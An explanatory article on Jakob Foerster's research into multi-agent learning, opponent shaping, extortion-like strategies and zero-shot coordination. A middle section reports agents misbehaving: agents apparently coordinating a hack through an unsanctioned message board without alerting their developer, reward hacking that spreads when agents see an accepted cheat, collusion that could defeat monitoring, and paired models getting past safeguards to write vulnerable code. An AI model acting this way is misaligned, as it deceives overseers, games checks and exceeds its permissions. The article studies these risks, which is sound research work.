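# Jakob Foerster on opponent shaping, cooperative AI and multi-agent risks

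## Jakob Foerster and the risks of many AI agents acting together

Jakob Foerster is a machine learning researcher and an associate professor of engineering science at the University of Oxford. He studies what happens when several AI systems learn and act in the same environment, where they may cooperate, exploit one another or interfere with one another by accident.

His earliest publications are in neuroscience, on birdsong and bats' sense of direction. He then took a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford, with internships at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, and worked at Facebook AI Research in California before joining the Oxford department in autumn 2021, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Jakob Foerster*. There he leads FLAIR, the Foerster Lab for AI Research. In September 2024 he returned part-time to his former employer, by then called Meta, to help build a team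 on multi-agent approaches to AI, as Cashin-Garbutt (2025) reported in *Deep RL and the future of AI*. In 2026 he became founding director of BOLD, a government-backed lab that joins five research groups from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*. He told the podcast TalkRL in 2023 that when he started his doctorate, researchers were taking up deep reinforcement learning but had not realised that putting learning agents together was an important problem.

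Several early papers that Foerster co-wrote gave the field its basic tools. In *Learning to communicate with deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016), he and three colleagues trained agents that developed their own signals for solving a task together. COMA (2018) estimates how much each agent contributed to a shared reward by comparing the result the team can expect from that agent's action with the result it could expect if only that agent had acted differently. Foerster also helped develop QMIX, another method for training teams, and a widely known benchmark based on the video game StarCraft.

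### Why several learners are harder than one

In this literature, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In self-play, researchers train agents together as one team or against copies of themselves. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

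Foerster told TalkRL that two things make learning with several agents hard. He calls them non-stationarity and equilibrium selection.

Non-stationarity means that the problem changes while the agent is learning it. A model trained on a fixed dataset faces the same task throughout training, and its developers can check its progress on examples they held back. When an agent learns alongside other learners, the consequences of its actions change whenever the others update their policies, so behavior that once earned a reward may later be penalized. Its actions also end up in the others' training data and so affect what they learn next. LOLA, a method Foerster developed with colleagues, builds on this effect to influence how another agent learns.

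Equilibrium selection is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each choose between silence and betrayal. In one common version, each serves one year if both stay silent and two years if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other serves three years. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium in a single round, even though both would prefer mutual silence.

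Repeating the game adds other equilibria. In one, both players use tit for tat, staying silent in the first round and then copying the other's last move. Betraying saves a year now but brings retaliation later, so neither player gains by it if the game is likely enough to continue. Unconditional betrayal is still an equilibrium, because a player who alone switches to silence serves three years a round instead of two. This equilibrium is much worse for both players than tit for tat, and Foerster said that ordinary reinforcement learners invariably reach it when they train side by side.

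This difficulty goes away in two settings. If one developer controls every agent on a team, the developer can look for the joint policy with the highest team reward. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium policy is good enough, because no opponent can beat it on average. Finding one can still take enormous computing power, as in poker. Most of the famous victories of game-playing AI, including those in chess and Go, came in games of this second kind. Outside these settings, developers have no such guarantee. Agents in a general-sum game, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, can lead each other to outcomes that none of them wants. Agents with a common goal but separate training may have learned incompatible habits, which is the problem of zero-shot coordination.

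Foerster thinks learning agents already meet everywhere, so these risks matter beyond a specialist field. He gave TalkRL the example of a Waymo and a Tesla on the same road. Both cars record the encounter, the data goes to each company's training centre, and the next day's cars drive slightly differently. Language models write text that people and other models read, and developers later train new models on it. This is why he said that "every deployed machine learning system becomes a multi agent learning problem". "Every" is probably too strong, because the claim fits systems that developers keep retraining on fresh data much better than it fits a model that sorts parcels and never changes.

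In the same interview Foerster admitted to a large misjudgement. He had begun his doctorate with the intuition that intelligence comes from interaction between agents, and that language is the high point of that interaction, so he tried to get agents to develop communication from scratch. Training large language models on human text turned out to be a faster way to simple reasoning. "Ilya was right and I was wrong," he said, evidently referring to Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, who years before had asked him whether he had tried a bigger network. Foerster still thought that systems that go radically beyond human ability might need to learn from their own data and from one another. But the agents that interact in the world today are mostly language models, and he developed many of his best-known methods on small networks that play games.

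### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and 42 co-authors tried to identify what could go wrong when large numbers of advanced agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, published the work in February 2025. Foerster led the section on miscoordination. According to a note on the title page, authorship does not entail endorsement of every claim, so the other sections are not evidence of his opinions.

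Hammond and colleagues leave aside dangers that could arise in essentially the same form with a single AI system. They sort the remaining failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. To illustrate it, the group ran a driving experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already old by then. They fine-tuned one copy on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle (move right) and the other on Indian rules (move left). GPT-4 Vision turned pictures of a two-lane road into text descriptions, and each driver model answered with an action such as changing lane or holding its speed. In every simulation, an ambulance came up from behind, and the run counted as a failure if the two cars' moves conflicted and blocked its path. The American and Indian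 drivers failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while two copies of GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

The experiment is a clear example of two agents that share a goal and fail together, even though each behaves correctly by the rules it learned. The 77.5% figure does not estimate how often real cars would collide because of incompatible habits. The experimenters built those habits in on purpose, and they say the set-up leaves out complex sensors and continuous control.

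Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals where at least one could have done better without making another worse off. This includes overfishing as well as war. Their example is GovSim, a benchmark in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage a shared fishing lake, a common pasture and a pollution problem. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

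Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. From 2017 many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that set prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 28% in two-station markets where the algorithms spread, and by 9% across all markets with competition. Algorithms can collude without being programmed to, because a pricing system that learns from profit can find that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. Collusion also matters for AI safety, since many proposals for controlling powerful AI have one model check another, which fails if the two collude.

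Seven risk factors cut across these failures:

- Information asymmetries. One agent knows something another does not, and they bargain badly or deceive.
- Network effects. A small change in one agent or one link alters the behaviour of the whole group. When the group had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles over and over in different styles, its answers to factual questions about them got gradually worse.
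- Selection pressures. Training and competition between developers can favour agents with undesirable traits.
- Destabilising dynamics. Agents that react to one another get into feedback loops, as trading algorithms did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.
- Commitment and trust. Agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would benefit both sides, though the power to commit also makes threats more credible.
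- Emergent agency. A group can have goals or abilities that no member has alone.
- Multi-agent security. Groups open new lines of attack. Jones and colleagues split the job of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time and the pair 43%.

Hammond and colleagues complain that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They therefore recommend testing models in groups, developing secure protocols for dealings between agents, and working to extend methods that let agents give one another incentives to cooperate to state-of-the-art models. They also suggest identifiers for individual agents, public records of which AI systems depend on which, and clearer law on who is liable when several agents together cause harm. They would like advice from people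 who already regulate multi-agent systems, especially in finance.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* was largely a forecast when it appeared in early 2025, and it acknowledged that most of the risks had not yet emerged. Of its thirteen case studies, three are historical events, seven come from earlier research and three are new experiments done for the report. None of the historical events involved a language model. According to the section Foerster led, miscoordination will tend to shrink as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. It should persist longest where agents have to decide in a split second or where communication is impractical. Conflict and collusion are different because they arise from the agents' goals, and greater ability may make them worse.

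### Evidence from 2026

Real cases came sooner than that cautious language suggested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the inquiry. None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). This comes close to collusion in the sense above, and it happened outside a toy setting.

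Experiments are better for finding causes, which an incident cannot show. The most thorough so far are by Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent again in every round. Every agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents therefore failed the test or reported it, while cheating agents made it pass.

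Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the effect comes from what the agents were told about the rules, not from the presence of other agents. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence, given only to the teams, which said that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who saw an empty file without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The baseline therefore varies, and the jump from 4% to 94% is the more dramatic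 result. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat still raised the rate substantially, from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for its sibling gpt-5.6-terra.

Catching cheats only partly deterred later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code still cheated, even though it was nearly always labelled "rejected". Warnings from an honest teammate worked better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat on file was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

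Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. This looks more like the network effects on the 2025 list than like collusion, since seeing a working example was enough and the agents had no need to agree on anything. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Every task was a programming problem with one broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

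### Is aligning each agent enough?

A sceptic might say that none of this needs a separate field, because if each agent reliably follows the intentions of the person it works for, groups of such agents will behave well too. Vaid's own data give this view some support. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. On this reading, the other models had a weakness that appeared when they were among other agents, and better training would remove it.

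For cheating that spreads by example, I think the sceptic is at least half right. But a developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen 7% and had no hint of 94%, so finding the weakness still requires testing the models together. The good result may not carry over to other settings. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

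The argument is weaker for the other failures. Both models in the driving experiment followed the traffic rules they had learned, but the ambulance still could not get through. Two agents that loyally serve people with conflicting interests will continue the conflict, perhaps faster than the people would have. Hammond and colleagues go further, arguing that capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may still end up in arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. This is a claim about what is possible in theory, not how likely it is, but it is enough to show that aligning each agent does not by itself guarantee a good result for the group.

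Foerster has also worked on the safety of single AI systems. He co-wrote "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" (2024), a survey by Usman Anwar and many colleagues. Hammond and colleagues cite it to support their point that the safety of even one advanced AI system is far from solved. He also co-wrote *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which presents a method for using language models to generate varied prompts that make another model misbehave, so that its developers can find its weaknesses and train against them.

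Foerster has also taken positions on weapons. His homepage links to an open letter to Germany's Social Democratic Party against armed drones, and to another in which AI researchers oppose FCAS, the European project to build a new combat aircraft and accompanying systems.

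## Opponent shaping: influencing how other agents learn

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns. Foerster and his colleagues introduced it in 2017 as a way for self-interested learners to escape mutual betrayal in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The "opponent" need not be an enemy, since both sides can gain in most of the games below.

### Why naive learners defect

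In this game, researchers call staying silent "cooperating" and betraying the other player "defecting". Each year in prison counts as a reward of −1, so two tit-for-tat players each average −1 a round, and two players who always defect each average −2.

A naive learner improves its policy as if the other player's policy were fixed. With these rewards, defecting gains exactly one point in the current round, whatever the other player does. Cooperating can increase a player's total reward only by making the other player more likely to cooperate later, which is worth two points a round. If the other player reacts only to the learner's last move, cooperating must therefore raise the chance of cooperation in the next round by more than about 50 percentage points. Few of the random policies at the start of training respond that strongly, so both learners drift towards unconditional defection.

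### How LOLA works

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed LOLA to take the other agent's learning into account.

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that fix the two agents' policies. In the prisoner's dilemma each agent has five: its probability of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the total reward agent 1 can expect, with later rewards counting slightly less, and V₂ is the same for agent 2. A naive agent 1 takes small steps uphill on V₁:

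θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The gradient ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which a small change to θ₁ raises V₁ fastest, and δ is the size of the step.

LOLA climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead, which is the reward agent 1 can expect after agent 2 has taken its next learning step. LOLA treats agent 2 as naive, so that step is Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is agent 2's step size. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

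V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The added product measures how far agent 2's learning step goes in a direction that benefits agent 1. Agent 1 has some control over this, because agent 2 learns from agent 1's behaviour and so Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. Differentiating through Δθ₂ gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂]

The first term in the brackets is naive learning and the second is the shaping term. In the shaping term, ∇₂V₁ describes which changes in agent 2's policy would help agent 1, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how a change in agent 1's policy would redirect agent 2's learning. Their product favours changes to agent 1's policy that lead agent 2 to learn what is good for agent 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 does better if agent 2 cooperates more, and agent 2 learns to cooperate only if doing so brings a better response from agent 1. The shaping term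 therefore pushes agent 1 towards reciprocity, although nobody programmed tit for tat into it.

In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 a round and played tit for tat with a probability of 81%. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and played tit for tat with a probability of 20.8%. (The 20.8% cannot be the share of naive pairs that cooperated, since their average would then have been about −1.8.) When a LOLA learner met a naive one, the LOLA learner got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54. The LOLA learner came out ahead, but both did better than the naive pairs.

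In those runs each agent had exact gradients and could read the other's parameters, which is rarely possible outside a toy game. When the learners had to estimate gradients from sampled play, the LOLA average fell to −1.17. Foerster and colleagues also tried the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid and earn a point for any coin they pick up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80% of the time, and about 60% when they had to infer the other's policy from its moves. Learning from sampled play is difficult partly because the shaping term contains second derivatives. *DiCE* (2018), by Foerster and several co-authors, introduced an estimator that gives correct estimates of derivatives of any order from such samples.

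### The tandem game

LOLA can also leave both agents worse off than naive learning. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, imagined two agents on a tandem bicycle, facing opposite directions. They pedal with forces x and y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. Their losses, which each wants to keep low, are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

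The squared part penalises the agents for pushing against each other, and the rest reflects that pedalling forwards is easier. Naive agent 1 follows the gradient of −L₁, which is 2 − 2(x + y), and agent 2's gradient is the same. Both stop changing when x + y = 1, where the two losses sum to 0.

The shaping term is the product of two rates and η. Agent 1's reward changes at the rate −2(x + y) as agent 2 pedals harder, so agent 1 benefits if agent 2 eases off. Agent 2's gradient changes at the rate −2 as agent 1 pedals harder, so agent 2 will learn to ease off. The shaping term is therefore +4η(x + y), which pushes agent 1 to pedal harder. The same calculation applies to agent 2, so both pedal harder on the assumption that the other will ease off, and neither does. Setting 2 − 2(x + y) + 4η(x + y) to zero gives x + y = 1/(1 − 2η). With η = 0.1, x + y is 1.25 and the losses sum to 0.625.

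Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Their version of LOLA keeps a term that the original drops, which arises because ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁. This makes the overshoot larger. At the same step size, x + y settles at 4/3 and the agents' average loss is 4/9.

Arrogance does even more damage in the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and a driver who goes straight beats one who swerves. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) set the penalty for a crash at −100. Two LOLA learners averaged −85.96, because each kept going straight to make the other swerve.

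Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), combines LOLA with LookAhead, an older rule that anticipates the other agent's next step but does not try to change it. SOS reduces the shaping term when it would oppose LookAhead's direction too strongly, or when the learners are near a point where naive learning would stop. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to stable points of this kind if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. In the tandem game its losses averaged 0, and in the prisoner's dilemma it played tit for tat about as well as LOLA.

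SOS still assumes the other agent is naive, which is false when both agents are shapers. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) removed this assumption by training neural networks to produce a pair of update rules, each of which correctly accounts for the other's step. COLA converged for a wider range of assumed step sizes than LOLA did. In a game where one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can refuse, it was the only method they tested that reliably found the even split, and only when the assumed step was large. In the prisoner's dilemma, every method they tested ended in mutual defection when the assumed steps were small. Earlier work had attributed LOLA's arrogance to its false assumption about the other agent. But COLA still overshot in the tandem game, so the arrogance must have a deeper cause, which Willi and colleagues call "a fundamental open problem".

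### Shaping over many steps

LOLA accounts for only one learning step ahead and requires a model of how the other agent learns. M-FOS, a method from Lu and colleagues, requires no such model and plans over many steps by treating shaping as a second, outer game.

Each step of the outer game is a whole episode of the inner game, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The state is the pair of policies the two agents have just used. The M-FOS agent's action is to choose its own policy for the next episode, and its reward is what that policy earns in that episode. Between episodes, the opponent updates its policy by its own method. An outer game lasts 100 episodes, and the M-FOS agent is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm to maximise its total reward over all of them. The agent can therefore give up reward in early episodes to influence what the opponent learns,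 and earn more in later ones as a result.

Lu and colleagues paired the methods against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, with these average rewards per round:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

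The naive learner does worse against M-FOS than it would by always defecting, which guarantees a payoff of at least −2. M-FOS plays tit for tat until the opponent is cooperative enough, then alternates between exploiting it and defecting. The naive learner adjusts only a little after each episode, so it always responds too late.

To test whether slowness was the whole explanation, Lu and colleagues let another opponent see M-FOS's next policy and work out its best reply before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. It had found something close to zero-determinant extortion, a strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner punishes defection but reciprocates cooperation only most of the time. The victim's best reply is to cooperate fully, and the extortioner gets the larger share of the gains.

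M-FOS's win over LOLA is less solid than it looks in the table, because Lu and colleagues report the better of their two training methods for each pairing. The genetic algorithm produced the −0.73, but with ordinary reinforcement learning M-FOS got −1.03 against LOLA's −1.02, which is effectively a draw. The cooperation between two M-FOS agents also relied on staged training. They trained first against naive learners and then gradually against each other, because learning together from scratch is unstable and depends heavily on where the agents start.

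Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified M-FOS for larger games, where it uses one policy to shape and another to play. Their version, Shaper, merges the two into one recurrent network (a network with a memory) and carries the memory from one episode to the next, so that it can track how the opponent changes. In a finite prisoner's dilemma, Shaper scored −0.1 a round and its naive opponent scored −2.8, nearly the worst possible.

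The result was very different in a grid world built on the same dilemma, where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and the mix each one holds sets its odds of playing each move when they meet. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode, while Shaper earned 22.44 and its naive partner 21.49. Early in a trial, Shaper picked up most of the coins, especially the "defect" ones. The partner was left with "cooperate" coins and learned that collecting them earned reward.

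Khan and colleagues also found a flaw in the Coin Game, which earlier shaping research had relied on. The positions of agents and coins often show who has just defected, so a method with no memory can do well. A skilled agent can also hold back a beginner's learning just by reaching every coin first. Success in the Coin Game is therefore weak evidence that a method can shape opponents in complicated settings.

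### Cooperation or extortion

The same technique thus produced near-total exploitation in one game and a large mutual gain in another. The main objection to opponent shaping as a route to cooperative AI is that a shaper pursues its own reward, so whether the other agent benefits depends on the game and on how well that agent can defend itself. Khan, Foerster and their colleagues accept this point in the ethics statement for Shaper, where they write that shaping "can be used for good and bad".

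The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes how M-FOS learned to extort weaker learners without any special incentive to do so. When its reward was the average of both players' rewards, it led every opponent tested into full cooperation. The technique can therefore serve good ends, but a company whose agent bargains for its customers has little reason to choose that reward. Some people punish extortion even when doing so leaves them worse off, which can force a fairer deal, but the learners that M-FOS exploited did not discover this defence. If the only protection is a more sophisticated learner, whoever can afford the most computing power has the advantage.

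Foerster and colleagues argue that shaping stabilises cooperation when every agent does it. In the LOLA experiments, a naive learner facing a LOLA learner could improve its result by switching to LOLA. An agent that anticipated the other's LOLA step gained nothing further, scoring −1.17, against −1.04 for an ordinary LOLA learner in its place. Foerster and colleagues took these results as a sign that two LOLA learners are in a stable equilibrium, at least among methods that follow gradients. They had no proof, and they warned that an adversary using a broader search might still find a way to exploit LOLA.

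Five years later M-FOS found one, at least in its genetic version. The hope then shifted to pairs of M-FOS agents, which do cooperate. This too is an empirical finding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article leaves theoretical guarantees to future work, along with the question of whether two M-FOS agents could settle on a bad equilibrium.

Khan and colleagues' results give a further reason for caution. They took shapers trained only against naive learners and had them play each other in the grid world. Two Shaper agents earned 16.48 each, about three times what naive pairs get. But Shaper and M-FOS together earned only 7.32 and 5.08, and M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, another shaping method, earned 1.35 and 1.91, less than naive pairs get. None of these agents had trained against other shapers, so they might have done better with practice. Still, it is not enough for every agent to shape if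 they do so differently, because agents meeting for the first time also need compatible ways of cooperating.

An agent may be able to influence a learner without playing the game. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022), Foerster and three colleagues studied adversaries that can alter only the parts of a learner's observations that don't affect its rewards or what happens next. They proved that such an adversary cannot influence a learner that stores a separate value for every situation, so the attack depends on the learner generalising across situations, as neural networks do.

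### Towards larger models

Newer methods try to make shaping cheap enough for large networks. Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2025, works by changing the "advantage", the standard measure of how much better an action is than the agent's average in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), which brings the method to investment decisions, gives the rule. For two agents it comes to:

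new advantage = own advantage now + βγ × (own past advantages, discounted) × (other's advantage now)

β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The product favours actions that also benefit the other agent if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the other if it has gone badly. This graded form of tit for tat fits into PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without second derivatives, and it works with more than two agents.

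*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reported the first tests on language models. Two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, played by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". A naive copy received the previous round's outcome and updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper also received a running count of all outcomes so far and updated only after five episodes, so its training covered several of the opponent's updates.

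In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, players score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the other player 0. Two naive models ended at 1.00 each, while the shaper scored 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, averaged over five training runs. When a naive model was given a running count of outcomes within each episode but not the shaper's training, both players still scored 1.00, so the extra information alone does not explain the result. The shaper first cooperated much less, then held its cooperation rate steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. The opponent could have scored at least 1 a round by always defecting, so a learner that explored more might have avoided being exploited.

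Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by going after a stag together but each can catch a hare alone. Naive pairs mostly hunted hares and averaged a payoff of 1.30 each. With a shaper, both players got 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also got mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only after doubling the shaper's payoff for it from 3 to 6. That is weaker evidence, since the shaper no longer had a temptation to defect.

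The model was tiny even by the standards of 2025. The agents could not talk, so the experiments did not test whether negotiation would make shaping easier or harder. The opponent also learned only from its games with the shaper. If a company retrained a model on data from millions of users, any one user's influence would be diluted, unless many of the users were copies of the same shaper.

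## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

Foerster uses a game with ten levers to explain why it is hard to cooperate with a stranger. Two players who cannot confer each pull one lever, and they earn money only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay $1 and the tenth pays 90 cents. Each lever shows what it pays, but nothing distinguishes the nine $1 levers from one another.

A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the $1 levers. Any of them will do, because both players learn the choice together. But when players from two such pairs meet, they match only if both pairs settled on the same lever. The chance of that is 1 in 9, so they earn about 11 cents on average. Strangers would earn 90 cents every time by choosing the 90-cent lever, the only one they can each single out independently. Pairs trained by self-play never choose it, because they can earn $1 by learning to pick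 the same $1 lever.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues, including Foerster, named the general problem zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Developers may agree on a training method in advance but not on the policies it produces, and their agents must cooperate the first time they meet. The group had in mind cars from different manufacturers meeting in unfamiliar traffic. Researchers usually measure this ability with cross-play, running one training method several times and pairing agents from different runs. If agents do much worse in cross-play than in self-play, they probably depend on conventions, meaning arbitrary signals or habits they picked up by training together.

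### Why Hanabi became the test

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own. The team tries to build a stack of cards from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a perfect score of 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The team starts with eight tokens and gets one back for each discard. Three wrong plays end the game, and under the usual scoring rule the team then scores zero.

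Hints in Hanabi are scarce, so good players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. If two players have agreed to point out a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play it". A partner who doesn't know the agreement learns only that the card is green. Hanabi therefore tests whether players can work out each other's intentions, which chess and Go do not require in the same way. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a benchmark for AI in 2019.

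Foerster had begun with self-play. He and his colleagues developed the Bayesian Action Decoder, which was the first learning agent for Hanabi in that setting, according to *Learned Belief Search* (2021). Its successors average about 24 points with their own partners. But he soon found that two runs of the same algorithm could produce completely incompatible teams. Agents trained with one successor, SAD, scored 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with SAD agents from other runs. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and a partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

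Foerster told TalkRL that he chose not to train the agents on large numbers of human games, because he wanted to find out what kind of algorithm learns to coordinate sensibly without human data.

### Other-play

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected reward, J(π₁, π₂). Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, maximises

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here φ is a random symmetry of the game, a relabelling of situations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. The agent therefore looks for a policy that still works when its partner makes arbitrary choices differently.

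In the lever game, a relabelling can swap the $1 levers among themselves but can't change which lever pays 90 cents. Suppose each player pulls the 90-cent lever with probability p and otherwise pulls a $1 lever. If both pull $1 levers, the relabelling makes them match one time in nine. The expected payment is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is 11 cents at p = 0 and peaks at 90 cents at p = 1.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the ways of shuffling the five colours. Each agent sees every training game through its own random shuffle, so a hint about one particular colour cannot acquire a private meaning. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method. Adding other-play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Without other-play, an additional training task in which agents predicted whether each card was playable raised it to 17.65. The two together reached 22.07, so other-play accounts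 for only part of the improvement. Some private conventions survived because shuffling the colours doesn't affect them. For example, an agent could still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

The group then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Other-play scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. Hu and colleagues called the results preliminary. Teams made three wrong plays in 45% of the other-play games and 85% of the self-play games but were allowed to keep their points, so these averages are higher than they would be under the usual rule.

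### Off-belief learning

Other-play removes conventions that depend on a symmetry. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tried to remove all conventions and then put some back in a controlled way.

An off-belief agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, while it expects everyone to play its own new policy π₁ from now on. The value it assigns to a situation is

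V(h) = E_{s∼B₀(h)} [ V^π₁(s) ]

where h is what the agent has seen and done, B₀(h) is its belief about the hidden state s if π₀ had produced the past actions, and V^π₁(s) is the expected reward from playing π₁ from that state on.

At the first level, π₀ acts at random. A random player has no reason for calling a card red, so the agent learns only that the card is red. No hidden meaning can form, because the agent never learns from the connection between what its partner did and what the partner knew. In practice, a neural network generates hands that fit the literal information. The training program simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply from these hands, and the agent learns from the simulated outcome instead of the real one.

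A small game shows why past and future actions need different treatment. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is or decline. The team gains 10 points for a right answer, loses 10 for a wrong one and gains half a point if Bob declines. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or quit and gain 1 point. Self-play pairs use the light, but half of them learn that it means "cat" and half that it means "dog", so agents from different pairs score +10 or −10 together. An agent that learns the best reply to a random partner quits, because it expects Bob to ignore the information. The off-belief agent ignores the light but expects Bob to act sensibly on what he sees, so it removes the wall and earns 5 points with any partner trained the same way.

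To restore conventions, Hu and colleagues repeat the training with the first-level policy as the new π₀. The second-level agent assumes that its partner shared useful facts, so it can infer that a card mentioned in a hint is probably worth playing. Each further level builds on the previous one in the same way. Each level has only one correct policy, so separate training runs should end up with nearly the same one.

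The Hanabi scores below include games with a "clone", a network trained to imitate people on an online game site:

| Method | Own partner | Partner from another run | Human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
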